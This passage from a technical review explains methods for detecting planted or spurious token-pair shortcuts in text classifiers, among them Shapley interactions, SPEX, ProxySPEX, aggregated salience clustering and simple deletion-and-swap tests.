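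The people who marked these pairs recorded what justifies the label, without access to the classifier, so their marks would be a poor guide to a planted shortcut. Someone asked to justify the label of "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" would probably mark "charming" and "fun". An explanation that matched those marks exactly would miss "zeroa" and "onea", the tokens that determine the prediction. People may well also mark "always" in a premise and "never" in a hypothesis, but neither classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava tested relied on that pattern.

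The results give some evidence that a method can do well on faithfulness but poorly on agreement with people. Shapley-based pairs did comparatively well on comprehensiveness, but on SNLI with BERT their phrase pairs agreed with people less than random ones did (30.2% against 33.8%). High agreement would be good evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier reasoned as people do, and a developer looking for shortcuts suspects that it doesn't.

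### The number of pairs in a long text

SNLI sentences are short, so scoring every pair is feasible. A text with n tokens contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number grows roughly with the square of the length. To compute every pair's interaction in the full text, a developer has to run the classifier on the original, on each text with one token missing, and on each text with two tokens missing:

| | 20 tokens | 500 tokens |
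|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 124,750 |
| Runs of the classifier | 211 | 125,251 |
| Groups of three tokens | 1,140 | 20,708,500 |
| Possible subsets of the text | 1,048,576 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

These runs measure each interaction only with all the other tokens present. The Shapley indices also require measurements on smaller subsets of tokens, so they are infeasible to compute for 500 tokens without sampling.

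The search takes far fewer runs if the developer already knows one token of the pair. A token in a 500-token text has only 499 possible partners, and testing them all takes 1,000 runs. A salience method that ranks "zeroa" first and "onea" 200th is therefore more useful than its precision of .5 suggests, provided the developer thinks to look for a partner. Baniecki and colleagues likewise suggest breaking down the score of one token at a time instead of examining all pairs at once. But if a method ranks both tokens low, the developer has no obvious token to start from.

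### Searching for a few strong interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking every pair by assuming that only a few groups of tokens matter to any one output. This property is called sparsity. They write the classifier's output as a sum with one term for each possible group of tokens:

output for a masked text = sum over every group k of (−1)^(number of tokens of k still present) × F(k)

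F(k) is the Fourier coefficient of group k. Each term changes sign whenever one of its tokens appears or disappears. For the four two-token cases used earlier, the coefficients are:

| Case | Constant | Each token | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Exclusive-or | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

The pair's coefficient is a quarter of its interaction, so it distinguishes all four cases. The difficulty is that a text of 500 tokens has 2⁵⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX looks for the large ones as follows:

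1. Choose which tokens to mask according to a fixed pattern, so that the coefficients collapse into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one.
2. Repeat this with shifted versions of the pattern. Each shift either flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which tokens belong to its group.
3. Work out the group from its sequence of flips. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages sent over a noisy line, so the small coefficients in the same sum usually do no harm.
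4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look again.

SPEX uses three such patterns. With the settings that Kang and colleagues chose, it needs about 34,000 runs for 500 tokens, roughly a quarter of the number needed to test every pair. It can also find groups of up to about five tokens. For 20 tokens it needs about 17,000 runs, so testing all 190 pairs is better for someone who only cares about pairs.

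Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and DROP with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the question-answering datasets, they measured how likely the model was to give its original answer when parts of the text were missing. They judged an explanation by how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each token or sentence a single score.

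In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. Using sentences as units gives far fewer combinations than using words. The result again shows agreement with people, although it is harder for a model to answer such a question from the text without using the marked sentences than for a sentiment classifier to work without using the word "charming".

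One example uses GPT-4o mini and an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model nevertheless rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. In the single-token scores, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to this error. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. That seems plausible, but replacing "trolley" with "tram" in the prompt would have tested it directly.

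### Using decision trees to save runs

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times for one explanation still takes a lot of computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by using a second property, hierarchy, which means that when a group of tokens has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When they removed one member from the strongest groups, over 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest.

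ProxySPEX masks random parts of the text, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient boosted trees to predict them. Gradient boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree that checks whether "zeroa" is present, and then whether "contoken" is, represents that pair. ProxySPEX can calculate the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees without running the language model again, and about 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

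Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs. On film reviews with DistilBERT, it took about a third as long as SPEX. Across film reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, it predicted the outputs for masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a weighted sum of single-token effects. The question-answering tests used a version of Llama, but the paper gives different versions in its main text and appendix.

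Hierarchy should help ProxySPEX find a planted AND shortcut between two tokens, because each token also has its own coefficient and a tree can improve its fit by splitting on either one first. In an exclusive-or shortcut, both single-token coefficients are zero. For example, in the pair of identical sentences "The shop is not open", splitting on one "not" doesn't improve the fit until the tree also splits on the other. Butler and colleagues found that the trees did poorly on simulated data with strong groups of five tokens and no strong smaller groups. ProxySPEX may therefore miss exclusive-or pairs, which Shapley values also miss.

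The main measure in both studies has two weaknesses as evidence about pairs. A random mask removes half of the tokens on average, so the measure mostly tests the model on badly damaged text, and the results may depend on what replaces the missing words, as they do for LIME. An explanation can also predict the outputs well overall while omitting a pair that causes little of the variation, since most random masks remove at least one of the pair's tokens. Testing either method on a classifier with a planted pair would be more informative, though it would not provide any evidence about order.

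### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer who hasn't thought of film ratings is unlikely to find them by reading a few heatmaps. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) instead combine the explanations of many texts. They keep the five tokens with the highest salience in each text, then group the texts whose top tokens are similar. They use the gradient norm to measure salience because it did best on planted shortcuts in BERT.

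The first test of this method used a two-token rule planted in SST2. BERT followed the rule in all the test texts that contained it. When the texts predicted to have one of the two labels were sorted into three groups, one group contained all 227 texts with the complete rule and no others. But grouping the texts by one of BERT's internal vectors, without salience scores, gave the same result. Either planted token alone might also be enough to produce such a group, so the test doesn't clearly show that the method recovers both.

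On natural reviews, grouping by salience isolated numerical ratings much better than grouping by BERT's internal vector. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and sorted them into five groups. In one salience-based group, the most salient tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". They had independently found 245 reviews containing a numerical rating by searching for phrases such as "3 out of 10". The salience-based group included half of these reviews, and 98% of the reviews in it contained a rating. In the best group based on BERT's internal vector, only 12% did.

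This is some of the best evidence that the planted-pair results hold for natural text. On planted pairs in BERT, the gradient norm did much better than integrated gradients, and integrated gradients also performed poorly on the ratings. The evidence is indirect because a review can contain a rating that the classifier ignores. Most of the ratings missing from the group had at most one digit among the five most salient tokens. The gradient norm may have missed the rating in those reviews, or BERT may have relied on other words.

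Grouping can also reveal patterns that people might not think to search for. In the Wikipedia comments, every text in one dense group of harmless comments began with "redirect talk:", a prefix found in more than 1% of the test set. The group shows that the pattern exists and that its words are salient, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's prediction requires both words.

Ebert and colleagues say their approach works with any salience method, provided it reliably identifies the important tokens. Combining many texts reduces random errors, but if a method consistently ranks "contoken" near the bottom, that token will be missing from every text's top five.

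*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on image classifiers with planted artefacts that the user doesn't know to look for. The explanations were ineffective at revealing these artefacts, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also made a classifier appear to rely on an artefact when it did not. Individual words are easier to see than a blur, but a heatmap shows the connection between two words, or their order, no better than it shows a blur.

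The automated search by Ravuru and Srivastava doesn't depend on salience scores. But it can only find patterns that its language model generates, and a language model may be no more likely than a person to produce an arbitrary pair.

### Checking a suspected pair

Once two tokens are under suspicion, a developer can test them directly, and this works even for models that are only available over the internet. Suppose a company's classifier labels the message "The K7 I bought in Leeds works well" as urgent, and a salience method highlights "K7" and "Leeds". The rest of the message clearly suggests that it isn't urgent. Four edits narrow down the rule:

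| What makes the message urgent | Delete "K7" | Delete "Leeds" | Delete both | Swap them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "K7" alone | Not urgent | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Either word | Urgent | Urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Both words, in any order | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Both words, in this order | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |

Labels alone can be misleading, because two independent cues might each be too weak for the classifier to label the message urgent but strong enough together. The labels would then match the third row. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing logits. Deleting both words lowers the logit more than deleting one if the cues are independent, but not if the classifier needs both.

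The edits are also uninformative if the other words already support the prediction. In a message about a fire, deleting "K7" and "Leeds" may not change the prediction, even if the classifier has learned the rule. The developer should also insert the words into other texts, preferably ones with the opposite label. With 100 calm messages, the developer can compare the originals with versions that contain "K7", "Leeds", both words in one order, and both in the other. Adding two unrelated words to another copy of each message shows how much insertion alone affects the classifier. This takes 600 runs, far fewer than testing every pair in a single 500-token text.

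Varying the distance between the words is also worthwhile, because a classifier may need them to be close together. The developer should also repeat the deletions with a different replacement.

Natural phrases need more careful edits. Swapping the numbers in "3 out of 10" gives "10 out of 3", and the prediction might change only because that wording is odd. Changing "3" to "8" keeps the phrase natural and tests whether the rating matters. Inserting "3 of the 10 actors" into a positive review tests whether the two numbers have the same effect when they are not a rating.
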